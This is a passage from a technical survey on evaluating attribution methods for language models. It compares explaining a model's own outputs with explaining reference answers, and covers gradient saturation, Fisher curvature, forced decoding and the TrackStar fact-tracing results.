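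The scheme produces fairly consistent judgements. Pairs of raters agreed on support in 88% to 92% of cases, depending on the dataset. But it is slow. By the end of the study, each rating took an average of 73 seconds for a conversational answer and 264 seconds for a summary. At 73 seconds per rating, collecting five ratings for each of 1,000 answers takes about 100 hours, and every new system needs another round of ratings.

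Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, applied the scheme to systems that return an answer with a supporting passage. They chose human ratings over labels written in advance because a question can have several good answers, each with several supporting passages. Natural Questions, the dataset they used, has one annotated supporting passage per question, and additional annotators later raised the average only to 1.57.

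Their results also show that comparing answers with a reference can miss whether the passage supports them. One system matched the reference answer on 53.3% of questions, but raters found only 51.0% of its answers supported. Another matched on just 41.1% of questions, but raters found 65.5% of its answers supported. Across systems, the correlation between exact matches and human ratings was only 0.45. Bohnet and colleagues traced disagreements to different wordings, outdated references and questions with more than one valid answer. Some disagreement is also expected because exact match doesn't take the passage into account.

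Automatic grading weakens the cost argument for using reference answers. Bohnet and colleagues used a language model trained to judge whether one text entails another. Its scores correlated at 0.96 with human ratings across systems but much less on individual questions, so it was better suited to comparing systems than to checking one answer. Ablation tests on the model's own answer need no grading.

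Human-written references can lack full support from their sources. Rashkin and colleagues found that the source article fully supported only 54.1% of the reference summaries in a news dataset, compared with 87.2% to 99.4% of the summaries from three models. In a dataset of conversations about Wikipedia topics, the figure for human replies was 15.6%. Evaluators who assume that a reference answer has good evidence should therefore check this in their dataset.

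People can use AIS ratings to evaluate a model's own text without a reference answer, but the ratings measure only whether a source supports the text, so they can't replace a test of influence. Rashkin and colleagues included a question-answering model that never saw the source document, so the document could not have influenced its answers through the prompt. About 15% of those answers were still both clear and supported by the document.

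### Short answers leave out irrelevant tokens

Suppose a museum opened in 1921, but the model writes "The museum first opened its doors to the public in 1912." Only the last word gives the year, so much of the loss on the whole sentence comes from ordinary phrasing. An attribution method that explains this loss may credit training examples that merely use similar phrases. A reference answer of just "1921" contains no such phrasing.

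Even one irrelevant token can change an attribution method's score. Akyürek and colleagues tested TracIn with and without the token that marks the end of every answer. Including it lowered the MRR by 0.25 with snapshots from the model's original training, but raised it by 0.06 with snapshots from fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues left such formatting tokens out of the loss in their FTRACE tests because the model predicts them almost perfectly.

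But an evaluator can shorten an output target too, by scoring only "1912" given the words before it. The evaluator must then decide which tokens express the claim, which is easy for a date and harder for a paragraph of advice. This difficulty is a better reason to develop ways of selecting tokens than to avoid long outputs altogether, since users often want long outputs explained. Yu and colleagues also list their reliance on one-token answers as a limitation.

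A contrastive target is another way to remove shared wording. Sindlinger and colleagues rank training examples both by their influence on a correct sentence and by that influence minus their influence on an incorrect one. The two sentences differ only in the property under study, so the subtraction should reduce the credit examples get for the rest of the wording.

### The evaluator may care about what the model knows

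The model in the earlier example names Sydney as Australia's capital but gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.3. A developer might want to know where the model picked up its partial knowledge of the correct answer, whichever city it names. An output target of "Sydney" would not address that question. This is the strongest reason for a reference target, because it would still apply if labels and grading cost nothing.

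It is hard to say when a model knows a fact. Akyürek and colleagues ask whether a model that produces a statement with 10% probability should count as knowing it, and they use the answer's rank instead. But a model can rank an answer highly without knowing the fact. A model that has often seen "BBC" in sentences about British broadcasters may guess "BBC" for Husain too. Akyürek and colleagues noticed that attribution methods tend to retrieve examples with the same answer as the query, so they added 100 such examples to each pool of candidates. For the Husain query, the embedding method's second result was a sentence about a BBC sitcom that doesn't mention Husain.

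A model can also infer a fact from text that never states it. For example, it can infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu. Attribution with a reference target can correctly credit the Honolulu sentence, but the evidence labels may count this as a mistake. Sindlinger and colleagues' retraining check helps with both problems. If a model still prefers the correct answer after training without the sentences that state the fact, it must have reached that answer some other way.

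## How the target changes the scores a method computes

A model usually gives its own answer and the reference answer different probabilities. In a longer answer, the early words also affect the probabilities it gives later ones. Both factors change attribution scores, even when the model, sources and method stay the same.

### Confident answers have small gradients

The last step of a language model converts one number per vocabulary token, the token's logit, into a probability. If $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, then

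$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For a one-token target $y$, the loss is $L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The second term has derivative $p_k$ with respect to $z_k$, and the first term adds −1 when $k$ is the target. The gradient is therefore the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the target's entry:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

The target's entry has size $1 - p_y$, the same factor that causes saturation in fact tracing. For example, the entry has size 0.02 if a model gives its output a probability of 0.98, but 0.95 if it gives the reference answer to a harder question a probability of 0.05.

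In the museum example, the model gives 1912 a probability of 0.70 and 1921 a probability of 0.25. Suppose each year is a single token and everything else is grouped into a third token with probability 0.05. The gradients for the three kinds of target are as follows, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

| Target | Entry for 1912 | Entry for 1921 | Entry for the rest | Length |
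|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (1912) | −0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Reference (1921) | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| Contrast (1912 minus 1921) | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.41 |

Attribution methods need the gradient with respect to the parameters or the input embeddings, not the logits. The chain rule supplies it:

$$\nabla_\theta L = J^\top (p - e_y)$$

Here $J$ contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each parameter, and $e_y$ is a list of zeros with a 1 at the target. For a one-token answer, $J$ depends on the prompt but not on the target, so the choice of target changes only $p - e_y$.

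TracIn multiplies the gradient of the loss on the target completion by the gradient of each training example. With a confident output as the target, the first gradient is small, which shrinks all the scores for that question together and leaves the ranking of training examples unchanged. The size of the scores matters when an evaluator adds them up over many questions or applies the same cutoff to every question. Output targets then tend to give the most weight to questions on which the model was unsure, and reference targets to those on which it gave the correct answer a low probability, including many it got wrong.

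Small gradients can also make a gradient method underestimate the effect of removing a source. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives its output a probability of 0.98, or log-odds of 3.89. One passage contributes 4 to those log-odds. Without it, the log-odds fall to −0.11 and the probability falls to 0.47, so the leave-one-out score, measured as the drop in log-probability, is 0.73. A gradient estimate multiplies the passage's contribution by the current slope of the log-probability, 0.02. The result is 0.08, about a ninth of the true effect.

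For the reference answer, which has a probability of 0.02, the leave-one-out score of the same passage is −3.27 and the gradient estimate is −3.92, only 20% too large in magnitude. An evaluator who checks a gradient method against ablation could therefore find it more accurate on reference targets simply because the slope better approximates the effect of ablation there. The contrastive target avoids this problem in this example because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between two logits, so its slope does not depend on the model's confidence. Both calculations give 4.

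### What rescaling to unit length repairs

In the museum example, dividing each gradient by its length removes the difference between 0.39 and 1.03, so the model's confidence no longer determines the size of the scores. But the two gradients still point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.98 between them in logit space. The rescaled scores for the two targets are therefore similar in size but still measure different things.

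For any one question, rescaling the target's gradient also leaves the order of the training examples unchanged, but rescaling the training examples' gradients can change it substantially. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* tested this with reference targets, searching 19.6 million sentences for the ones that state a given fact. Rescaling the training examples' gradients raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.064 to 0.266. It also helped find influential examples. After one further training step on a retrieved sentence, the target's probability rose by 0.65% on average, compared with 0.35% without rescaling. In a search of ordinary web text, the method without rescaling often retrieved long, irrelevant passages, whose gradients tend to be large.

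Rescaling does not fix another problem with completions of several tokens. The gradient of such a completion is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and dividing that sum by its length does not change the tokens' relative contributions. Suppose the reference reads "Inaugurated in 1921", and the model gives "Inaugurated" a probability of 0.01 and "1921" a probability of 0.25. The entries for these two tokens then have sizes 0.99 and 0.75, so the attribution may depend more on the unexpected verb than on the date. Routine phrasing can similarly dilute the signal in a long output.

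The balance between tokens affects results, at least on the training side. TRAK multiplies each training example's score by $1 - \bar{p}$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of the example's tokens. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* reports a mean reciprocal rank of 0.122 when this factor is applied to each token separately, and 0.001 when each example gets one average factor.

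Rescaling also cannot recover information that a small gradient has lost. In the same study, the rescaled method retrieved fewer passages that stated the fact or named its entities for the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 training passages naming both entities, than for somewhat rarer ones. One proposed explanation is saturation, since the model probably learned the common facts early in training. Ambiguous questions in the dataset also contributed to the drop.

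### Averaging over the model's own samples

Since a single sampled answer may be unrepresentative, an evaluator might sample many answers and average their attributions. This works for leave-one-out scores, where the average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence discussed earlier. It fails for ordinary gradient scores, because the gradients cancel:

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

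The first step holds because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 for any parameter values. In the museum example, the derivative of the sampled answer's log-probability with respect to the logit of 1912 is 0.30 when the sample is 1912 and −0.70 otherwise. The model answers 1912 in 70% of samples, so the two values cancel and the average is 0.70 × 0.30 − 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.

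TracIn's score is a dot product with this gradient, so every training example has an expected score of zero. Averaging over 100 samples still gives non-zero scores that can be ranked, but the ranking reflects sampling noise. The same holds for gradients with respect to the input word embeddings. Averaging over many questions does not help, because the expected gradient is zero for each question.

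Leave-one-out scores do not cancel in the same way because removing a passage from the prompt is a large change. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and the divergence between the old and new distributions grows only with the square of a small change, so it is zero to first order. Removing passage B gave an average score of 0.77.

An evaluator can summarise scores over samples in several ways. Averaging the squares of the gradient scores shows how strongly a training example affects the model's answers in general, but not which answers it favours. Grouping the samples by answer and explaining each group separately preserves that information. Rescaling every sample's gradient to unit length also prevents exact cancellation, but it does so by shrinking the large gradients of unlikely answers. In the museum example, the average entry for 1912 becomes 0.33 instead of 0, so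 the summary favours the answer that was already most likely.

The cancellation also requires sampling from the distribution whose log-probability the method differentiates, which in practice means sampling at temperature 1. Temperature sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the software draws a token. If one-token answers come from some other distribution $q$, the average gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the logits is $q - p$. At temperature 0.5, the probability of drawing 1912 rises from 0.70 to 0.88, so its entry in the average is 0.18 instead of 0.

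Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it puts all of $q$ on 1912, and the entry is 0.30. Nothing cancels, because the model gives the same answer every time. If the evaluator averages greedy outputs over many questions, the highest scores go to training examples that make the model more confident in answers it already prefers. With reference answers, $q$ is the distribution of answers in the dataset, so the average is the direction that training follows to bring the model closer to the dataset.

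### Choosing labels for the curvature correction

Influence functions involve a second choice between the model's text and the dataset's. Their score for a training example $z$ resembles TracIn's, with a matrix placed between the two gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta L(x, y; \theta)^\top\, (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z; \theta)$$

The matrix $G$ measures curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move in each direction. Inverting it gives less weight to directions in which a small step would change many of the model's predictions. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

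For language models of the usual kind, $G$ equals the Fisher information matrix. Calculating it takes a set of inputs $x_n$ and a label for each one. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, compare two versions:

$$F = \sum_n \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x_n)}\big[ g_n(y)\, g_n(y)^\top \big], \qquad \tilde{F} = \sum_n g_n(y_n)\, g_n(y_n)^\top$$

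Here $g_n(y)$ is the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x_n)$. The Fisher matrix $F$ uses labels drawn from the model. The empirical Fisher $\tilde{F}$ uses the dataset's labels $y_n$ instead, so despite its name it is not a sample estimate of $F$.

A model with two possible answers and one parameter, the log-odds of the dataset's answer, shows how much the Fisher and the empirical Fisher can differ. Let $p$ be the probability of the dataset's answer. The gradient of its log-probability is $1-p$, and the gradient of the other answer's log-probability is $-p$. The Fisher is therefore $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, which is also the exact curvature of the loss. The empirical Fisher is $(1-p)^2$.

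| Probability of the dataset's answer | Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.0004 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |

The empirical Fisher is 49 times too small on an answer that the model has learned well, and 19 times too large on an answer to which the model assigns low probability. Because an influence function divides by the curvature, the first error could inflate a score by a factor of up to 49 if $\lambda$ is negligible.

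Kunstner and colleagues show that the Fisher and the empirical Fisher converge if the model can represent the true distribution and has enough data for its size. They consider both conditions unlikely to hold for large networks. If a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the empirical Fisher approaches zero, while the true curvature generally does not. Estimating the Fisher need not take more compute, since drawing one label from the model per input gives an unbiased estimate. Their experiments concern optimisation, where a poor curvature matrix sends training in a bad direction, so they don't show how much attribution scores would change.

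*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the Fisher version for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. At each position in a training text, the model receives the true preceding tokens, but the label for the curvature calculation is a token sampled from the model's own distribution. The labels therefore don't match the text that the model receives next. According to the paper, this looks odd but is the correct way to approximate $G$. The gradient of the training example $z$ still uses the example's real tokens, because the model was trained on those.

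An evaluator can explain a reference answer and still draw the curvature labels from the model. But the two choices can become linked in methods that build the correction from the test questions. TrackStar, the method proposed in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combines a matrix of training gradients with a matrix of gradients from the test questions and their targets. Adding this second matrix, which reduces the weight of whatever the questions have in common, such as their template, raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365. Switching from reference answers to model outputs would change both the gradient being explained and the correction applied to it.

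Both of TrackStar's matrices have the form of an empirical Fisher, since they are computed from gradients on given text rather than on labels sampled from the model. The improvement shows that such a matrix can help with ranking even if it estimates curvature poorly.

### A forced prefix changes the later tokens

Under forced decoding on a reference answer, the model predicts the second token given the reference's first token, even if it would have started differently. The attribution for later tokens then explains how the model continues text it might not have generated.

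*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about where someone works, with the answer "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Once the model has read "Massachusetts", it can predict the rest whatever the question was. Suppose a passage in the prompt raises the probability of "Massachusetts" from 0.02 to 0.40, and each of the other three words has a probability of 0.95 with or without the passage. The passage's leave-one-out score is 3.00, and all of it comes from the first word. A method that explained only "Technology" would show no effect from the passage, even though the passage made the whole answer much more likely.

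Switching from an output target to a reference target usually changes both the prefix and the token to explain. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) varied only the prefix. They gave an English–French translation system three kinds of prefix: the beginning of a human reference translation, of the system's own translation, and of an unrelated French sentence. In every case they explained the system's most probable next token rather than the next word of the reference.

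Voita and colleagues used layerwise relevance propagation, which starts from the logit of that token and distributes it backwards through the network. The total stays constant at each step, so the shares of the English sentence and the French prefix add up to 1. They averaged the results over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length because the English sentence's share normally falls as the translation gets longer.

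The system relied more on the English sentence with its own prefixes than with reference prefixes, and it concentrated that reliance on fewer English words. Voita and colleagues suggest that the system's own translations are easier to continue because machine translations tend to have fewer rare words, simpler syntax and a word order closer to the original. The system's reliance on the English sentence dropped sharply at every position with unrelated prefixes, even after a single wrong word, and was spread over many English words.

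An attribution computed on human references can therefore understate how much a system relies on the original sentence when it translates freely. The evidence comes from one attribution method, which counted only positive contributions, and the comparison of prefixes used one system trained on a million sentence pairs. This evidence shows that the prefix matters, but not how large the effect would be for a modern language model or another attribution method. Researchers have also scored word alignments, which match each translated word to words in the original, under both forced and free decoding.

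### How far references lie from model outputs

The effects of probability and prefix should both be larger when the reference is unlike anything the model would write. Vamvas and Sennrich propose a way to measure this distance. They first compute the average log-probability per token of a text $y$, given the original sentence $x$:

$$\mathrm{score}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

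One way to compare test translations with a system's own output is to subtract the score of the test translation from the score of the system's best translation, then average the difference over the test set. When the test set pairs a correct translation with a faulty one, the test translation is whichever of the two the system scores higher.

| Origin of the test translations | Large system | Small system trained on its output |
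|---|---|---|
| Human translators | 1.2–1.3 | 2.5–2.8 |
| Commercial translation systems | 0.3–0.4 | 0.7–1.1 |

If the logarithms are natural, a gap of 1.2 means that the average token of the human translation is about 3.3 times less likely than the average token of the system's own translation. If both translations are 20 tokens long, the human one is about 26 billion times less likely overall. The gap also affects gradients. If a typical token of the system's translation has a probability of 0.80, the corresponding token of the human translation has a probability of about 0.24, and the size of the target's entry in the gradient rises from 0.20 to 0.76.

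The machine-made references came from four commercial services, not the systems under test, but they were still much closer than human references to what those systems would write. An evaluator who needs a fixed text for several models could therefore reduce the distance by using another system's translations, but would have to check them for errors. Vamvas and Sennrich caution that the measure is mainly useful for comparing test sets on one system. The small system's larger values don't necessarily mean it is twice as far from human text.

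The distance can change conclusions about real errors. In one test, the faulty translation lacks the German prefix "un-", so "unexpectedly" becomes "expectedly". The small system scored the correct version higher in 78.3% of pairs based on human translations and 93.9% of those based on machine translations. Part of this difference may come from sentence selection, since the machine-made version of the test kept only 180 of the 408 pairs and may have lost some difficult ones.

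### Forced and free decoding in model editing

Research on model editing directly compares forced and free decoding. An editing method changes a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to a question, and the evaluator checks whether the edit worked. Under forced decoding, the score is the share of the correct answer's tokens that the model ranks first.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) compares forced and free decoding for five editing methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the same prompts, answer length and scoring. Forced decoding replaces each wrong token with the correct one before the model continues, whereas in free decoding a wrong token affects everything after it. When the prompt was just the question, scores were between 0 and 0.14 lower with free decoding, and the largest fall was from 0.908 to 0.765, for WISE. When the prompt also contained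 instructions, scores fell by between 0.08 and 0.38.

Yang and colleagues also report a much larger gap, from about 96% to 38.5%, but that comparison changes the prompts, the stopping rule and the grading as well. The stopping rule alone had a large effect. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model answered "April 1st", as expected, but then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". A test that stops at the length of the reference would miss the continuation, and an attribution with the reference as its target would not explain it.

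Newer editing methods show the same gap after a long series of edits. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026), the method AlphaEdit scored 0.912 under forced decoding and 0.604 under free decoding on one dataset. The paper's own method scored 0.937 and 0.830, so the two methods differed by only 0.025 under forced decoding but by 0.226 when the model wrote its own answers. On reworded questions, however, AlphaEdit scored slightly higher with free decoding (0.514) than with forced decoding (0.497).

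Liu and colleagues tested how well forced decoding separates questions a model can answer from those it cannot. They asked an unedited Llama model 2,000 questions, and a second model judged that only about 33% of its answers agreed with the reference. Under forced decoding, the Llama model ranked 40.6% of the reference tokens first on the questions where its answer agreed, and 37.6% on the rest. Requiring an exact match was no better. It counted only 0.5% of the agreeing answers as correct, because the model worded them differently from the reference.

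These studies score answers rather than attributions, so the gaps they report do not apply directly to attribution methods. But they show that a model can predict much of a reference answer's text without being able to give that answer. A high probability for the later tokens of a reference is therefore weak evidence that the model drew on a source containing the fact.

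## What goes wrong when the model's answer is wrong

When a model's answer differs from the dataset's, an evaluator can make two mistakes. If the target is the reference answer, a method can get credit for finding evidence that the model did not use, and the evaluation misses the source of the error. If the target is the model's output but the evidence labels were made for the reference answer, a method can lose credit for correctly finding the source that led to the wrong answer.

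### Credit for evidence the model did not follow

Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital, although its training data include a labelled passage with the right answer. An attribution method that takes "Canberra" as its target ranks that passage first and gets full marks, but the test doesn't check whether the method can find the source of "Sydney". If the evaluator reports the result as success in tracing the model's answers, the total includes an answer that nobody traced.

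The misleading text may still appear near the bottom of the ranking, because text that makes "Sydney" more likely usually makes "Canberra" less likely and so should get a negative score. Mean reciprocal rank and recall at $k$ don't measure what is ranked there. An evaluator who looked there would have trouble picking out the text that promotes "Sydney", because text that promotes "Melbourne" also lowers the probability of "Canberra".

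Sindlinger and colleagues found a related error when they trained a model without the sentences that link certain pairs of entities. Some of its answers to other questions improved. The model trained on the full corpus failed to pick Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, but a model trained without the text about Warsaw got it right. They attribute this to Warsaw no longer competing with Prague as an answer. The text behind the original error was about Poland, so evidence labels for a question about the Czech Republic would not have marked it.

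### Lost marks for finding the misleading source

A numerical example shows the second mistake. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Assume each right answer rests on the passage labelled as evidence, and each wrong answer on some other passage. An evaluator compares two methods by how often their top-ranked passage is the one labelled as evidence. One method perfectly traces the model's outputs to the passages they rest on. The other is a search engine that always ranks the labelled passage first, without using the model.

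| | Perfect tracer of outputs | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled passage ranked first, 70 right answers | 70 | 70 |
| Labelled passage ranked first, 30 wrong answers | 0 | 30 |
| Score on the evidence labels | 70% | 100% |
| Share of answers traced to the passage the model used | 100% | 70% |

Under these assumptions, the perfect tracer's score equals the model's accuracy. A search engine would beat it by finding the labelled passage for just 71 questions. If a better model gets 90 answers right, the same tracer scores 90%, and a reader might conclude that the attribution method had improved.

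More lenient metrics can hide the problem. If the tracer ranks the labelled passage first for every correct answer and second for every wrong one, its mean reciprocal rank is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85, and its recall at 10 is perfect.

The assumptions can fail for both right and wrong answers. A right answer may rest on something no annotator would mark. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, then replaced the questions with empty strings. The model kept its original choice in 68.4% of the cases it had answered correctly and 55.4% of those it had answered wrongly. A wrong answer may rest on the right passage, which the model misread. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, classified answers by whether they came mainly from the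 supplied text or from the model's memory. Drawing on the wrong source raised error rates by up to 70%, but drawing on the right source did not guarantee a correct answer.

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $q_r$ the share of right answers that rest on the labelled passage, and $q_w$ the same share for wrong answers. The perfect tracer then scores

$$a\,q_r + (1-a)\,q_w$$

If 60 of the 70 right answers and 5 of the 30 wrong ones depend on the labelled passage, the score is 65%, while the search engine still gets 100%.

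Ding and Koehn's verb test, whose labels follow the verb form the model chose, allows a similar calculation for real methods. They report pass rates separately for right and wrong choices, so we can calculate what each method would have scored if the label had stayed on the grammatically correct noun. In one set, their Transformer chose the wrong form 40.6% of the time. Each sentence in that set has one singular and one plural noun, so for the wrong choices, this change would turn every pass into a failure and every failure into a pass.

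| Method | Label follows the model's choice | Label fixed on the correct noun |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 89.5% | 55.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.9% | 49.1% |
| Plain gradient | 72.3% | 61.6% |

For SmoothGrad, the pass rate was 87.9% on right choices and 92.0% on wrong ones, so the figure in the last column is 0.594 × 0.879 + 0.406 × (1 − 0.920) = 0.555. With fixed labels, the plain gradient moves from last place to first, because it passed only 63.2% of the tests on wrong choices and the remaining 36.8% would count as successes. An evaluator using fixed labels would therefore have recommended the method that was worst at identifying the noun that apparently misled the model.

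A training-data benchmark can have the same flaw. In *DataDignity*, Li and colleagues trace the model's own response but count the article behind the question, or a rewritten version of it, as the source. The benchmark also contains "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but delete or alter the facts that answer the questions. The models were trained on the articles and their variants, which seem to include the anti-documents, but an anti-document never counts as a valid source. If a model repeats an altered fact from one, a method that correctly identifies that document gets no credit.

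A search can also find the labelled article from the question alone. For ordinary questions to Qwen2.5-7B, one embedding search found a valid source in its top ten 70.9% of the time when the query included both the question and the response, but only 7.3% of the time with the response alone. Some gap is expected, since a short answer such as a date matches many documents. But a search that relies mainly on the question will tend to return the labelled article whether the response is right or wrong.

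### Removing sources instead of labelling them

An evaluator can remove sources and measure the effect on the model's answer. This requires no evidence labels, so no label can conflict with the output. Suppose the tracer returns the misleading passage for one of the 30 wrong answers. Removing that passage lowers the probability of the wrong answer, so the tracer gets credit. The search engine returns the labelled passage, which played no part in the answer. Removing it should not lower the answer's probability, so the search engine gets no credit. On the 100 questions, the tracer now scores 100% and the search engine 70%.

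Zhou and colleagues used this approach on errors whose cause was in the prompt. They asked models each question with and without a wrong suggestion and compared the answers. In a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the suggestions made 51% of otherwise correct answers wrong. That fell to 40% after training meant to help the model report what had influenced it. Because training changed how often the models followed suggestions, Zhou and colleagues measured influence again on each trained model's own answers instead of using labels written in advance, which would not have reflected the change.

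Removal tests have their own weakness, because their results depend on how the evaluator removes parts of the input. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. All their tests used output targets, measuring the probability of the label the model had predicted. When they deleted the highest-scoring words, the leave-one-out method came first. When they replaced those words with likely alternatives, a method that also works by replacing words came first. When they used a third procedure, built to resemble the remaining method, that method came first. Removal tests therefore avoid the conflict with reference labels but don't provide a neutral standard.

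A removal test that uses only reference targets also can't show where a wrong answer came from, though it can identify text that would help the model reach the right one. Suppose a passage raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.10 but leaves the probability of the model's wrong answer at 0.80. The passage gets a score of 0.69 on the reference target, so a method that finds it does well, even though the passage didn't make the model's answer any more likely.

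### TrackStar: support and influence at scale

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same facts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through C4, a web text corpus of 365 million passages and about 160 billion tokens. Their 5,415 queries are prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", each with a reference target, here "USA".

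Their attribution method, TrackStar, compares gradients after the rescaling and curvature correction described earlier. It compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, and for C4 the stored gradients take up 87 terabytes.

Chang and colleagues tested support by searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, with an average of 2.5 labeled as evidence for each fact. They tested influence by measuring how much one further training step on a retrieved sentence raised the target's probability, averaged over the top ten sentences for each query. The comparison included BM25 and Gecko, a text-embedding model.

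| Sentences chosen by | Gain in the reference answer's probability | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 0.90% | 0.365 | 0.496 |
| Evidence labels | 0.52% | – | – |
| BM25 | 0.41% | 0.592 | 0.773 |
| Gecko | 0.31% | 0.620 | 0.794 |

BM25 and Gecko were much better at finding sentences that state the fact, but the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised the target's probability more than twice as much as BM25's did, and more than the labelled sentences did. The pattern was the same in a search of all of C4, where TrackStar had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.338 and a probability gain of 2.11%, compared with 0.687 and 0.83% for BM25.

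The influence test uses no evidence labels, but its target is still the reference answer. The model's own answer differed from the reference on 1,592 of the queries, or 29%. For those, the gain measures how far a passage pushed the model towards an answer it had not given. Chang and colleagues report the results separately for right and wrong answers, always with the reference as the target:

| Sentences chosen by | Mean reciprocal rank, model right | Mean reciprocal rank, model wrong | Gain, model right | Gain, model wrong |
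|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence labels | – | – | 0.32% | 1.10% |
| BM25 | 0.591 | 0.593 | 0.30% | 0.66% |
| TrackStar | 0.358 | 0.379 | 0.69% | 1.42% |

The split between support and influence also appears on questions the model answered correctly, where its answer matches the reference. Wrong answers therefore cannot explain the split.

TrackStar scores slightly better on support, and about twice as high on influence, when the model is wrong than when it is right. BM25's influence score also doubles, though BM25 ranks sentences without using the model. Chang and colleagues conclude that the retrieved sentences are not necessarily better for the questions the model gets wrong. The correct answer starts with a lower probability, so a training step can raise it further. As a result, these questions make up 29% of the queries but contribute about 46% of TrackStar's total influence score. The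 overall figures alone do not show how many questions the model got wrong.

The proportion of wrong answers depends partly on how the facts were sampled. The model was right on only 32.4% of the full set of 1.2 million facts. Its accuracy on the sample was 71%, partly because the sample balances common and rare facts and limits the number that all three of the study's model sizes got wrong. Under the assumptions of the 100-question example, a perfect tracer of outputs scored against labels for the reference answers could reach at most 71% on the sample and about 32% on the full set.

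### What the 1,592 wrong answers show

For one analysis, Chang and colleagues switched to output targets. They used TrackStar to retrieve ten passages from C4 for each of the 1,592 wrong answers, then used a separate model to check whether each passage entailed that answer.

For 28.5% of the wrong answers, at least one of the ten passages did. Many of these answers were also correct, though they differed from the reference. For Ricky Gervais's occupation, the model answered "actor" and the reference was "comedian", but he is both. The model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom and the dataset in Australia, but each country has a Victoria Park. Another question was which country "City" is in. The reference was Finland and the model answered the United States, but it is hard to say how a model should interpret such a question.

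Entailing passages made up only 7.1% of those retrieved. A much larger share matched only in part, for example by naming one of the two entities or sharing part of a name. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model often guesses from partial information. In one case, the prompt asked for the language of "Présent", and the model answered English instead of French. One of the top passages came from a website with repeated notices that an entry is only available in English. The passage doesn't mention "Présent", but it may have strengthened a general tendency to answer "English".

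However, partial matches alone don't show that the model guessed. Sindlinger and colleagues found that, among the top ten sentences for facts their Wikipedia-trained model had learned, only 19% contained both entities and 66% contained just one. Right answers also draw on general associations, or at least attribution methods credit partial matches for them.

The 28.5% figure is rough. A manual check found that the model used to judge entailment had a false-positive rate of 13% and a false-negative rate of 11%. Errors of this size could shift the result noticeably, since an answer counts towards the 28.5% if any one of its ten passages passes. The analysis also can't establish that the model learned its wrong answer from the passages, because it classifies them by content without measuring how much they raised the probability of that answer.

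Even so, the results show that "wrong" covers several situations. In a test like this, an answer is wrong if it does not match any accepted form of the reference. That difference in wording or content causes the mismatch with the evidence labels, whether or not the answer is false. If a method traces "actor" to a passage about Ricky Gervais's acting career, neither the model nor the method has made a mistake, but the result may still count as a failure under labels for "comedian".

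Any score on wrong answers depends on how common such cases are. Chang and colleagues started with 1,593 wrong answers when preparing a set for other researchers. They removed clearly ambiguous facts by hand, along with responses that did not follow the prompt's format. This eliminated 39% of the apparent errors and left 966.

The analysis also weakens the assumption that each wrong answer comes from one other passage. If the 28.5% applied to the 30 wrong answers in the earlier example, about nine would have a passage that states what the model said. An annotator could label those passages and test an output tracer against them. The other 21 might come from many weak associations, with no single passage to label. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a reason to expect this. They argue that training and evaluation reward guessing when a model is uncertain,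 so it can produce a plausible error that appears nowhere in its training data.

### Later work on tracing errors

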